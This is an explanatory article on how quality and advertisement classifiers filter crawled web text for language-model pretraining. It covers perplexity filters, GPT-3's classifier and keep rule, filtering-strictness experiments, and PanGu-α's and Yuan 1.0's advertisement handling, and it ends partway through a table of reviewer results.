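# Quality and advertisement classifiers for web text in language-model pretraining, and their effects on model behaviour

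## Why crawled web text is filtered, and how a filter is measured

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This procedure treats an encyclopaedia article and a casino advertisement the same way, so the model gets better at producing whatever kind of text it is trained on. The result is a base model, which later training turns into an assistant.

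Most of the text used to pretrain language models comes from the web. Web pages supply 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the training mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model whose developers published their data recipe. The usual raw source is Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, a free archive of over 300 billion pages maintained by a non-profit founded in 2007. Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.17 billion pages in a single instalment, fetched in two weeks. Compressed, the raw pages take up 82.79 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes) and the plain text inside them takes up 5.89, so most of what a crawler downloads is not prose.

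Crawled text is also not a representative sample of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that these crawls favour wikis, news sites and blogs, and lean heavily towards English. A filter can only select from the pages the crawler collected.

### What a crawl contains

Some of the junk is on otherwise good pages. Menus, footers and hidden page elements, which developers call boilerplate, surround almost every article. The rest of the junk is whole pages.

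*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough breakdown of web text by sorting a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, comment sections 8.3%, and listings such as site maps and search results 7.9%. Only 2.2% were from pages of spam or advertisements.

Wettig and colleagues measured that last figure after applying cleaning rules and removing duplicates, which had already eliminated the crudest spam. Their spam category is also narrow. It covers pages that consist mainly of spam, keyword stuffing or short ads, while a shop's promotional copy counts as a product page, and press releases and companies' descriptions of themselves have their own categories. Counting all of these as promotional, along with spam, raises the share from 2.2% to nearly a fifth.

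Crawled text can be worse in languages other than English. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 79.52% of the Chinese text in a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot was what it classed as pollution, chiefly pornography (68.72%). The figure for 2024 was 34.83%, so the mix varies a lot from year to year. These are percentages of tokens with three or more Chinese characters, not of pages. Spam repeats long stock phrases, so the share of polluted pages may well be lower. Even so, this text needs filtering before it is used for training.

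### The usual order of steps

*FLUX* (2026), which presents a new web-text pipeline, describes existing pipelines as largely alike in their core design. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, gives the common order as text extraction, then a language filter, then hand-written rules together with deduplication, and finally model-based filters.

Text extraction converts a page's code into plain text and is meant to remove the boilerplate. The extractor jusText, for example, splits a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, link density and proportion of very common words. Language identification then assigns each page a language, usually with a small classifier, and the pipeline drops pages in languages the developer does not want.

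Heuristic filters come next. These hand-written rules remove pages that are too short, too long or repetitive, that contain too many symbols or too few letters, or that come from blocklisted addresses. They account for most of the documents discarded. In *Olmo 3*, the rules, including the language check, removed 84.6% of documents. The next step is deduplication. *Olmo 3* first deletes exact copies, then near-copies that differ only in a header or footer, then long passages that recur across pages. This reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

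The quality classifier handles the text that remains after rule-based filtering. Rules measure surface features such as sentence length, stray symbols and repetition, so a page by a competent copywriter can pass every rule. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), who built a Turkish corpus, note in *MoganBert-TR* that rules do not remove text that is grammatical but worthless, such as gambling pages, advertising and pages written to climb search rankings.

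This order is common but not required. Yılmaz and colleagues ran their classifier before deduplication, and *Olmo 3* checks the language only after most of the other rules.

### From a page to a score

A quality classifier takes the text of a page and returns a number, commonly between 0 and 1. A developer trains it on examples of wanted and unwanted text, and it learns which features tell them apart. The wanted examples are often a reference set of trusted writing, as in OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3.

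The unwanted examples used to train a filter can include good pages. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, took up to 80,000 wanted examples per language and used the same number of random web pages as unwanted examples. They assumed that most random pages are not well structured or rich in knowledge. This is probably true, but nobody checked the pages individually, so some good ones were used as examples of what to reject.

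Pages that score above a threshold are then kept, and the rest are discarded. Messmer and colleagues set their threshold from the keep fraction, the share of pages they wanted to keep. Keeping 10% means setting the threshold at the score that one page in ten exceeds. Such a threshold depends on the other pages in the pool rather than on a fixed standard of writing quality, so a page discarded from one pool could be kept in a pool of worse pages.

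Two kinds of classifier do most of this work. The first is fastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, developed at Facebook. It stores a vector, a short list of numbers, for every word. To score a page it looks up the vectors of all the words, averages them into one vector for the page, and passes that through a single linear layer. In symbols, the output is

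$$p = f(BAx)$$

where $x$ records how often each word occurs as a share of the text, $A$ is the table of word vectors, $B$ is the linear layer, and $f$ is a function (the softmax) that turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1, one for each class.

Averaging word vectors discards word order. To recover some of it, fastText also stores vectors for short sequences of words, so that "free shipping" can count as a single feature. There are too many such sequences to list, so a hash function assigns each one to one of a fixed number of slots, and some sequences share a slot. Joulin and colleagues used fastText to classify half a million sentences in under a minute on an ordinary processor. However, fastText captures which phrases occur and very little about how the writer uses them. A consumer-protection article that quotes "free shipping" and "limited offer" a dozen times may score much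 like an advertisement.

The other tool is a BERT classifier, named after a model that Google released in 2018. It is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, typically with one or a few hundred million parameters. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer updates that vector with information from the tokens on both sides, so "free" ends up with different vectors in "free shipping" and "free speech". A final layer turns the result into a probability for each class. The model has already learned a language from general text, and the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled pages.

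The labels increasingly come from a language model much larger than the classifier. Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned a 140-million-parameter classifier on a million labels from a smaller language model, then on 80,000 labels from one with 405 billion parameters. The classifier gave the same format label as the 405-billion-parameter model on 91.8% of the pages where that model was at least 75% confident.

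BERT classifiers can often process only a short stretch of text. Messmer and colleagues scored pages with features from a multilingual model related to BERT. They used only the first 512 tokens of each page and assumed that these represent the rest. If a long article ends in a sales pitch, the pitch then has no effect on the page's score.

The Turkish project compared fastText and BERT directly. Yılmaz and colleagues had a language model grade about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. Trained on those grades, fastText reached about 54% accuracy. A Turkish BERT model gave the exact grade 70.7% of the time and came within one point 93.9% of the time, but it processed only about 96.5 documents a second. At that rate, the September 2026 crawl would take some 260 days. So they used BERT to label about 480,000 documents as keep or discard and trained a new fastText model on those labels. The new model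 processed about 8,880 documents a second, fast enough to finish the same crawl in under three days, and agreed with BERT on 94.4% of unseen documents. They describe this as no loss of accuracy, but the figure measures only agreement with BERT, and the new model was likely to repeat BERT's mistakes.

FastText remains so common because it scores text quickly on ordinary processors. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors with a classifier built on a language model, compared with 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors for fastText.

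### Precision, recall and the false-omission rate

Take an invented pool of 1,000 pages, of which 200 are good. A filter keeps 250 pages, and 160 of those are good.

| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| Discarded | 40 | 710 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of kept pages that are good, which here is 160 of 250, or 64%. Recall is the share of all good pages that the filter keeps, which is 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-omission rate is the share of discarded pages that are good, which is 40 of 750, or about 5.3%.

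People who check a filter by hand usually read a sample of the discarded pages, which gives them an estimate of the false-omission rate. On its own, that rate can be badly misleading. In the example, only about one discarded page in nineteen is good, yet the filter has discarded a fifth of all the good pages. A larger discarded pile makes the gap worse. Suppose the pool has 10,000 pages, again with 200 good ones, and the filter keeps 250, of which 100 are good. The filter has now discarded half of the good pages, but the false-omission rate is only 100 of 9,750, or about 1%. A reviewer who reads a hundred discarded pages will find roughly one good one and may well approve the filter.

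Getting from one measure to the other takes the size of both piles. If $P$ is precision, $F$ the false-omission rate, $K$ the number of kept pages and $D$ the number of discarded ones, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{PK}{PK + FD}.$$

For the first example this gives 160 / (160 + 40), the same 80%. A review that reports only $F$ leaves recall unknown.

The false-omission rate also needs a baseline, such as the rate a filter would have if it discarded pages at random, which equals the share of good pages in the pool. In the first pool that baseline is 20%, and the filter's 5.3% is about a quarter of it. In the second pool the baseline is only 2%, so the filter's 1% is a smaller improvement over random discarding, even though the rate itself is lower.

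Real rates can be far higher. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, used a language model to judge 5,000 crawled pages and compared its decisions with those of common heuristic rules. The model would have kept between 31% and 65% of the pages a rule dropped, depending on the rule. How bad these rates are depends on the share of all pages the model would have kept. If it would have kept half, a rule with a rate of 50% does no better than dropping pages at random. No people checked the model's labels. All three measures depend on some judgment of what makes a page good, so a different judge would produce different numbers.

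Which error matters more depends on how much text the developer needs. For a small training run, precision may be enough, since there are more good pages than the run can use. For large runs, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead prioritises maximising recall of useful documents, and deliberately keeping some middling and poor material for variety.

### Data, scores and behaviour

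A filter can change the composition of the training data, the model's scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers), and the model's behaviour, meaning what it writes, favours and refuses to do. Evidence that a filter changes one of these is not evidence that it changes the next.

A filter's effect on the data is the easiest to check because it requires only counting, with no model training. When Wettig and colleagues applied a popular fastText quality filter to their sample, product pages fell from 11.5% of tokens to 2.8%, while spam and ads fell only from 2.2% to 1.4%. The filter thus reduced the share of ordinary product pages much more than the share of pages that are almost entirely spam, which is probably not what most people expect from a quality filter. These figures don't show how the filter affects a model trained on the data.

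Large changes in the training data can leave the average score on one set of tests almost unchanged while greatly changing scores on another. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three text extractors and then through one fixed filtering pipeline. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so under more than one extractor. Models trained on the resulting datasets scored about the same on standard tests. For two of the extractors, the averages over three training runs were 28.3 and 28.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. But on questions about tables, models whose training data included a share of table-rich pages scored 11.9 with one extractor and 1.6 with another.

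Filtering can also lower scores. Yu and colleagues trained models of 2.8 billion parameters on the same web crawl, either raw or filtered by different sets of rules, and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on raw text scored 0.280. Filtering with the rules from the RefinedWeb corpus raised this to 0.301, while the rules from C4 lowered it to 0.241. Part of the drop may come from repetition, since C4's rules left so little text that the model went through it about eleven times, compared with three times for the raw text. But FineWeb's rules left about as little text, and the model trained on it scored 0.279, so it evidently matters which pages are removed as well as how many.

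A filter's effect on model behaviour is the hardest to establish. A multiple-choice test records whether the model gives the right option the highest probability, so it cannot detect whether the model starts advertising products when someone asks about mattresses. Zhang and colleagues cite users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, who found Chinese gambling and lottery phrases in the middle of the code it generated. Spam in the training data is a plausible cause, but such reports cannot show that a stricter filter would have prevented the problem. Showing that requires an ablation, in which two models are trained identically except for the filter and their writing is compared. Comparing only the base models leaves open whether any difference survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

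## 2019–2020: keeping pages that resemble trusted text

In 2019 developers had billions of web pages but no labels marking the well-written ones, so several of them kept pages that resembled text they trusted, such as Wikipedia articles, books or pages that people had chosen to link to. The trusted text was mostly decent prose, and a web page that resembled it probably was too. Facebook measured resemblance by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict a page, while OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted text from raw crawl.

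### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's pipeline for sorting Common Crawl into separate collections for 174 languages. The pipeline removes paragraphs that recur across pages, which made up 70% of the text, and identifies each page's language. For 48 of the languages, it then scores each page with a small language model trained on that language's Wikipedia.

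This is a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it. It works from counts of short sequences in Wikipedia, and reserves a little probability for sequences that never occur there. The score is the text's perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, that is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p(w_i \mid w_{i-4}, \dots, w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}.$$

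If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. A lower perplexity means the text's phrasing is more like Wikipedia's.

Wenzek and colleagues split the pages in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, with the lowest perplexities in the head. They set the boundaries separately for each language because raw perplexities are hard to compare across languages. The English model, for instance, was trained on over forty times as much text as the Gujarati one.

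Journalism and other well-written text mostly fell in the head, and lists of keywords got high perplexities. But some good writing with vocabulary far from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, also got high perplexities. Wenzek and colleagues therefore removed nothing based on the score and let users of the data decide what to filter.

*CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the web for pairs of translated sentences, used the same pipeline less cautiously in the same month, keeping only pages with low perplexity. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, notes that people often read the pipeline's three groups as high, medium and low quality. Its developers were surprised to find that their hand-written rules left the proportions of the three groups unchanged. Perplexity evidently measures something that such rules miss, though not necessarily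 quality.

In 2019, Wenzek and colleagues tested the score by training word vectors on each third and measuring their accuracy on analogies, such as which word relates to "Italy" as "Paris" does to "France". In English, accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. The order was the same in Polish, with a smaller spread (65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%). These results show that the tail is worse material for learning what words mean, but they provide little evidence about a model that writes whole paragraphs.

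They also trained BERT models on either the head or Wikipedia, and tested how well the models could tell whether one sentence follows from another. With roughly equal amounts of English text, models trained on the head scored 85.0% and those trained on Wikipedia 82.8%. The pages selected using Wikipedia were thus slightly better training material than Wikipedia itself, most likely because they were more varied.

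### GPT-3's classifier

OpenAI needed far more text for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl text tended to be of lower quality than curated collections. OpenAI therefore filtered it with a classifier even simpler than fastText.

The classifier first splits a page into words. It hashes each word into one of a fixed number of slots, much as fastText does with word sequences, and counts how many words land in each slot. Logistic regression then learns one weight for each slot. If $n_j$ is the count in slot $j$, $w_j$ its weight and $b$ a constant, the page's score is

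$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j n_j)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Words that are commoner in the trusted text push the score up, and words that are commoner in the raw crawl push it down. Word order plays no part at all.

The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, OpenAI's earlier collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Brown and colleagues relied on the judgement of Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's voters, who are not socially representative of people who write online, rather than having each text judged individually. The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, including good ones. A low score therefore meant only that a page's vocabulary was more typical of the crawl than of the positive examples.

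### The keep rule

OpenAI did not simply discard every page below a threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number $X$ from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if

$$X > 1 - s.$$

The filter keeps a page with a score near 1 even if the draw is tiny, but it keeps a page with a score of 0 only if the draw is above 1. The parameter $\alpha$, which Brown and colleagues set to 9, controls how rare large draws are.

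They drew the numbers with a function from the programming library NumPy, whose documentation gives the density of the distribution as $\alpha/(x+1)^{\alpha+1}$ for $x \geq 0$. The probability of keeping a page is the area under that curve beyond $1 - s$:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \int_{1-s}^{\infty} \frac{\alpha}{(x+1)^{\alpha+1}}\,dx = (2-s)^{-\alpha}.$$

The NumPy function draws values starting at 0, whereas the standard textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1. Using the textbook version in this rule would keep essentially every page, because $1 - s$ is never more than 1.

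With $\alpha = 9$, the formula becomes $(2-s)^{-9}$. The table gives the chance that a page is kept under this setting and under a looser one, $\alpha = 3$.

| Score | Kept with α = 9 | Kept with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Under the strict setting, even a page scoring 0.9 is more likely to be dropped than kept. A page scoring 0 has only a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, but there can be very many low-scoring pages. In a hypothetical pool of a million pages, where 10,000 score 0.99 and the rest score 0, the rule would keep about 9,140 of the high scorers and about 1,930 of the others, so more than a sixth of the surviving pages would have the lowest possible score.

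Brown and colleagues chose the rule to take mostly high-scoring pages while still including some unlike the reference set. The classifier can recognise only the kinds of good writing that its positive examples contain. If those examples include few recipes or repair manuals, a fixed threshold could remove nearly all such pages, while a random draw keeps a few. The draw also keeps some bad pages, because the rule does not distinguish them from unusual good pages with the same score. Brown and colleagues picked the value of 9 to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

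The filter reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original size. The remaining text, some 400 billion tokens, was still more than OpenAI needed, so the filter could discard many good pages without causing a shortage. GPT-3's training covered only 44% of the filtered crawl, but went through WebText's successor 2.9 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. These trusted sources therefore shaped the training data both as the filter's examples of good text and as heavily repeated training material.

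Brown and colleagues state that the filter improved the model's predictions on a range of text samples from outside the training distribution, but they give no figures or benchmark comparison, so it is hard to say whether it made the model better. An improvement can't be assumed, because Nait Saada and colleagues found in 2025 that such filtering does not necessarily improve a model's predictions even on the reference set.

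### How the recipe spread

OpenAI released neither the classifier nor the data, so other groups rebuilt them from the description. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) at EleutherAI, a research group that built open counterparts to GPT-3, did this for *The Pile*, an open corpus of 825 gibibytes drawn from 22 sources, including filtered Common Crawl. They replaced logistic regression with a fastText classifier that also used pairs of words, and they used OpenWebText2, their own recreation of WebText from Reddit links, as the positive examples.

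They first tried the whole Pile as the positive set, but found the classifier too insensitive, perhaps because a collection that includes court opinions, chat logs and computer code has something in common with a great many web pages. A reference set has to be fairly narrow for a classifier to separate web pages by their resemblance to it.

Gao and colleagues kept the random rule but set $\alpha$ to 3 because that left the amount of text they wanted. This setting kept 23.9% of the pages. A setting of 9 would have kept 6.0%, still several times the share that survived OpenAI's process. Part of that gap may come from OpenAI's other cleaning steps, but the share kept at a given $\alpha$ also depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed.

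Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) at Google trained a similar linear classifier for the large language model described in *GLaM*. They used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as positive examples and other web pages as negatives, and they too sampled pages with a Pareto draw. Google reused the approach for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, according to the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). Narang and Chowdhery (2022) mention only "high-quality web documents" in Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, without indicating that "high-quality" refers to a classifier's score.

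Meta (formerly Facebook) combined the two methods for its first Llama model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) began with the CCNet pipeline, including its language-model filter. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded every page that it did not class as a reference. Wikipedia's editors cite news reports, official documents and journal articles, few of which read like an encyclopaedia, so the filtering now favoured text that resembled the editors' sources as well as text that resembled their own writing.

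Pages filtered this way supplied 67% of Llama's training mix. Another 15% came from C4, a version of Common Crawl cleaned mainly with hand-written rules. Touvron and colleagues added it because mixing differently processed versions of the crawl had improved performance in their early experiments. They do not say why, but a plausible explanation is that each filter discarded useful text the other kept.

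*DataComp-LM* (2024) kept the fastText classifier but added instructions and question-and-answer posts to the kinds of text it treated as good. Many newer filters are trained on a language model's grades instead of a reference set.

### Filtered against unfiltered text

For most of these models, the developers published no test of the filter on its own, but Du and colleagues did for GLaM. They trained a smaller version of the model twice with the same settings, changing only the web pages in the mix. One run used the filtered pages (143 billion tokens) and the other used the unfiltered pages (about 7 trillion), so the filter had kept roughly 2% of the text.

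The model trained on filtered pages did consistently better on tasks that require generating an answer and on tasks that require choosing one, with a larger gain on generation. Du and colleagues plot these scores as curves and give no exact values. The test is good evidence that, in 2021, filtering this way gave better benchmark scores than not filtering. It doesn't show that 2% was the right amount to keep, because they compared only the two extremes.

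A comparison in *The Pile* favoured filtering less clearly. Gao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 gigabytes each of raw English Common Crawl and CC-100, which had been through CCNet's perplexity filter. The CC-100 model did much better on two standard language-modelling tests. On one of them, LAMBADA, which requires a model to supply the last word of a passage, it got 49.7% right, against 43.8% for the model trained on the raw crawl.

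They then measured how well each model predicted held-out text from the Pile, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The model trained on the raw crawl scored 1.13, against 1.33 for the one trained on CC-100. It did better on 21 of the 22 sources, all except film subtitles, with wide margins on computer code (0.93 against 1.65) and arXiv research papers (1.26 against 1.82). It did better even on the Pile's sample of English Wikipedia, which CC-100's filter had used as its standard, although the CC-100 model had done better on another test made from Wikipedia articles.

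Gao and colleagues blamed CC-100's filter, which they said removed too much variety by excluding pages whose perplexity was too high or too low. That explanation fits the results for code and research papers, but the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. CCNet also deletes repeated paragraphs, and differences in formatting may affect a measure that counts every byte. The results do show that the choice of test could determine whether the filtered corpus looked better or worse than the raw one.

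### When harder filtering made models worse

Leo Gao, the lead developer of the Pile, followed this up in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) by testing how strictly to filter. He used the same kind of fastText classifier, with OpenWebText2 as the positive set, and GPT-3's random keep rule. He built six training sets, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. The loosest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%.

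Each training set contained 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering required more raw crawl. Every model therefore had the same amount of text, and only the selection differed. If a developer instead filters a fixed pool more strictly, less text remains, and any harm might come from the shortage. Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested them on 13 tasks, without any further training for the tasks.

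As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. Some tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern. On almost every task, a less filtered model did better than the most heavily filtered one. The turning point differed between tasks. On LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels, performance began to drop when the filter discarded about 80% of documents. The drop was more sudden on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

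Gao explained this with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The classifier's score is a proxy for quality that may work well enough on ordinary pages, but a page can also score highly because it shares superficial features with pages popular on Reddit. As the filter gets stricter, pages that score highly for this reason make up a larger share of those that remain.

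This cannot be the whole explanation. If a page's score is its true quality plus independent, bell-shaped random error, stricter selection brings smaller and smaller gains in average quality but never lowers it. For models to get worse, the filter must also be removing something they need.

In a second experiment, Gao looked for that by training another classifier to tell self-published books from OpenWebText and using it to measure the share of book-like pages in each filtered training set. If the quality filter favoured good writing in general, stricter filtering should have raised that share, because junk pages don't resemble books. Instead the share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, and then fell sharply. The share of pages resembling biomedical abstracts followed a similar pattern but dropped earlier. In both cases the pages became scarce before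 scores fell on the matching task, LAMBADA for books and PubMedQA for abstracts. This order is consistent with the filter discarding good text of the wrong kind, but it does not prove that these losses caused the lower scores.

Gao did not expect the turning points to carry over to other classifiers, datasets or tasks, and the error bars reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. The results don't contradict GLaM's, because a filter that keeps 2% of the text may be well past its best setting and still beat raw crawl. Gao estimated that OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% of its crawl text, more than the strictest setting in the experiment. Whether this made GPT-3 worse is unknown. Books and other curated sources made up 40% of its training mix and may have restored some of the variety that the filter removed.

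## 2021: advertisements become a class of their own, and people check what was removed

The filters of 2019 and 2020 scored pages by their resemblance to trusted text and had no separate category for advertising. In 2021, the papers on two large Chinese models addressed advertising specifically. PanGu-α trained a classifier to detect advertisements and spam. Yuan 1.0 gave advertisements their own label, then checked samples of the text removed under that label to see how much good writing they contained.

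### Why a test of fluency passes advertisements

Much advertising is fluent, because someone paid a competent writer to produce it. *Web spam*, by Kilgarriff and Suchomel, describes how this affects linguists who build collections of web text. It compares two English collections, crawled the same way in 2008 and 2012. The biggest difference was the growth of web spam, which is text published to raise a page's search ranking. The word "jewelries" occurred 35 times in the older collection and about 18,000 times in the newer one, which was only about four times as large.

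Builders of such collections already used filters that checked for common words and a plausible share of grammatical words. These removed the obvious nonsense, so the remaining spam looked "quite like good text". One example is a description of a hair oil that restores shine and speeds up styling by 40%. Kilgarriff and Suchomel call it respectable English when read alone, but it was recognisable as spam because many other pages carried the same short sentences in a different order.

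A filter that scores one page at a time cannot detect that kind of repetition. Perplexity, the measure of predictability that Facebook used in 2019, doesn't help much either, because a sentence about soft, shiny hair is easy to predict. Deduplication should catch the copies, except when spammers replace words with synonyms so that the copies no longer match.

The line between marketing and spam is also unclear. Some companies pay people to write many coherent articles whose main purpose is to bring visitors to advertisements, and Kilgarriff and Suchomel were not sure whether a linguistic collection should include them. Anyone who trains an advertisement classifier has to decide how to label such articles.

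### PanGu-α's spam model

PanGu-α is a family of Chinese language models, the largest with 200 billion parameters. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021, *PanGu-α*) cut nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes, of which 715 gigabytes came from Common Crawl.

They filtered the crawl for advertisements several times. The first filter was a keyword rule meant to delete any document that contained advertising. It ran alongside other hand-written rules, such as one that deleted documents with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese characters. A keyword rule can delete a long article because of one promotional paragraph, and it misses advertisements that avoid the listed words. *DataCollector*, a code repository from the Chinese research institute Peng Cheng Laboratory with a link to the PanGu-α user group, warns that a lot of advertising and pornography often remains after such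 rules.

Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a fastText classifier to recognise spam. For the unwanted examples, they picked 10,000 junk documents out of Common Crawl by hand, whereas OpenAI had used random crawl pages for GPT-3's filter. The wanted examples came from a corpus of high-quality Chinese text. Picking by hand misses the kinds of junk that nobody has noticed yet, as Kilgarriff and Suchomel had already pointed out about spam.

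A quality classifier modelled on GPT-3's then scored each document, and the pipeline dropped those below a threshold. A separate filter removed documents with more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive ones.

After each round of processing, Zeng and colleagues checked the results and adjusted the rules and thresholds. People read random samples of the processed text and judged how fluent it was and how much advertising, spam and repetition remained. Because people could read only a tiny fraction of the data, the team also trained a 350-million-parameter model on 30 gigabytes of the processed text and measured its perplexity on a set of good documents. They took a lower perplexity to mean that the filters were better.

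Training a small model on filtered text is a sensible way to test the filters, though Zeng and colleagues do not report the scores. Both checks covered only text the filters had kept. A reader who counts leftover advertisements will tend to prefer the stricter filter, even if it discards many good documents. The small model was always trained on 30 gigabytes, so its scores could not reflect a loss of quantity, and they would reflect a loss of variety only if the good documents happened to include what was missing.

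### Yuan 1.0's pipeline

Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, released the 245-billion-parameter model Yuan 1.0 in September 2021. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021, *Yuan 1.0*) aimed to build a Chinese corpus large enough to train it without repeating any text. They started with 866 terabytes of Common Crawl data from 2017 to 2021, and added books, encyclopaedias and public collections of web pages and news.

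Hand-written rules for coarse filtering first discarded paragraphs that did not end in proper punctuation, then articles with fewer than 30 Chinese characters or less than 60% Chinese characters. By this point the Common Crawl portion had shrunk by 98.6%, from 866,304 gigabytes to 12,200, presumably because most of the crawl is not in Chinese. The next rules converted traditional characters to simplified ones and checked the text against a list of 9,759 sensitive words. A "black" word removed the whole article, while a "blue" word removed only its paragraph. The last rule removed junk symbols.

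A BERT classifier then sorted the remaining text into three classes: high quality, low quality and advertisements. Inspur's technical white paper on the model, *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书* (2022), defines high-quality text as fluent and containing some knowledge, and low-quality text as not fluent. It describes advertisements as fluent but repeated too often, and the class also includes website notices and disclaimers, such as a warning not to reproduce an article without permission.

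Most of the training labels came from automatic methods. Inspur ranked sampled sentences by their perplexity under a Chinese GPT model, and people read from the top of the ranking to decide where the disfluent text ended. A second method looked for menus and other text with little content by comparing the number of keywords with the text's length. Text caught by either method became a low-quality training example.

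Advertisements needed a different method because they pass a perplexity test. A BERT model turned each distinct sentence into a vector, and a search program counted how many other sentences had very similar vectors. Sentences with enough close matches became examples of advertisements. The rest counted as high quality unless staff caught them by hand or with extra rules.

These labels have predictable errors. An advertisement with original wording has no near-copies, so it could enter the training data as good text, while a stock sentence from weather reports has thousands of near-copies and could enter as an advertisement. The finished classifier estimates how much a text resembles the sentences that had many near-copies, without counting copies of the text itself.

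To correct some of these errors, Inspur staff ran the trained classifier on other sampled text and looked for good text it had labelled low quality and poor text it had labelled high quality. They corrected the training examples and retrained the classifier, repeating the process until it kept most of the good text and removed the obvious junk. They did not expect it to separate good from poor text precisely.

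The classifier removed about 2 terabytes of text, half of it as advertisements. Wu and colleagues also removed duplicates from the high-quality text. They give these sizes for each source:

| Source | Before filtering (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 866,304 | 4,200 | 0.5% |
| Public datasets | 16,797 | 268 | 1.6% |
| Encyclopaedias | 37 | 10.5 | 28% |
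| Books | 4,020 | 655 | 16% |

The final corpus came to 5.02 terabytes, over four-fifths of it from Common Crawl.

The Common Crawl data shrank from 12,200 gigabytes after the Chinese-text rule to 4,200 at the end, and the classifier can account for only about 2 of the 8 terabytes lost. The sensitive-word list, the symbol rule and deduplication must have removed the other 6 or so, but Wu and colleagues do not say how much each removed. They also do not break down the classifier's 2 terabytes by source or explain why nearly three-quarters of the encyclopaedia text disappeared.

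### Reading the discarded advertisements

Wu and colleagues were unsure whether to discard the advertisements. They reasoned that an advertisement can be a complete and meaningful piece of text, so some might be worth recovering, and they decided to have people read them.

The data sat on 36 nodes, the separate computers of a cluster. On each node they drew two samples from the advertisements and gave them to different reviewers, to limit the influence of any one person's taste. The reviewers recorded what percentage of each sample was high quality. Wu and colleagues published the results for 12 of the nodes, which the table lists from the highest average to the lowest:

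| Node | Sample 1 (%) | Sample 2 (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc04 | 6.59 | 6.48 | 6.5 |
| cc03 | 2.88 | 3.43 | 3.2 |
| cc02 | 2.17 | 1.85 | 2.0 |
| cc05 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.3 |
| cc06 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| cc10 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| cc01 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| cc08 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| cc11 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| cc07 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| cc09 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
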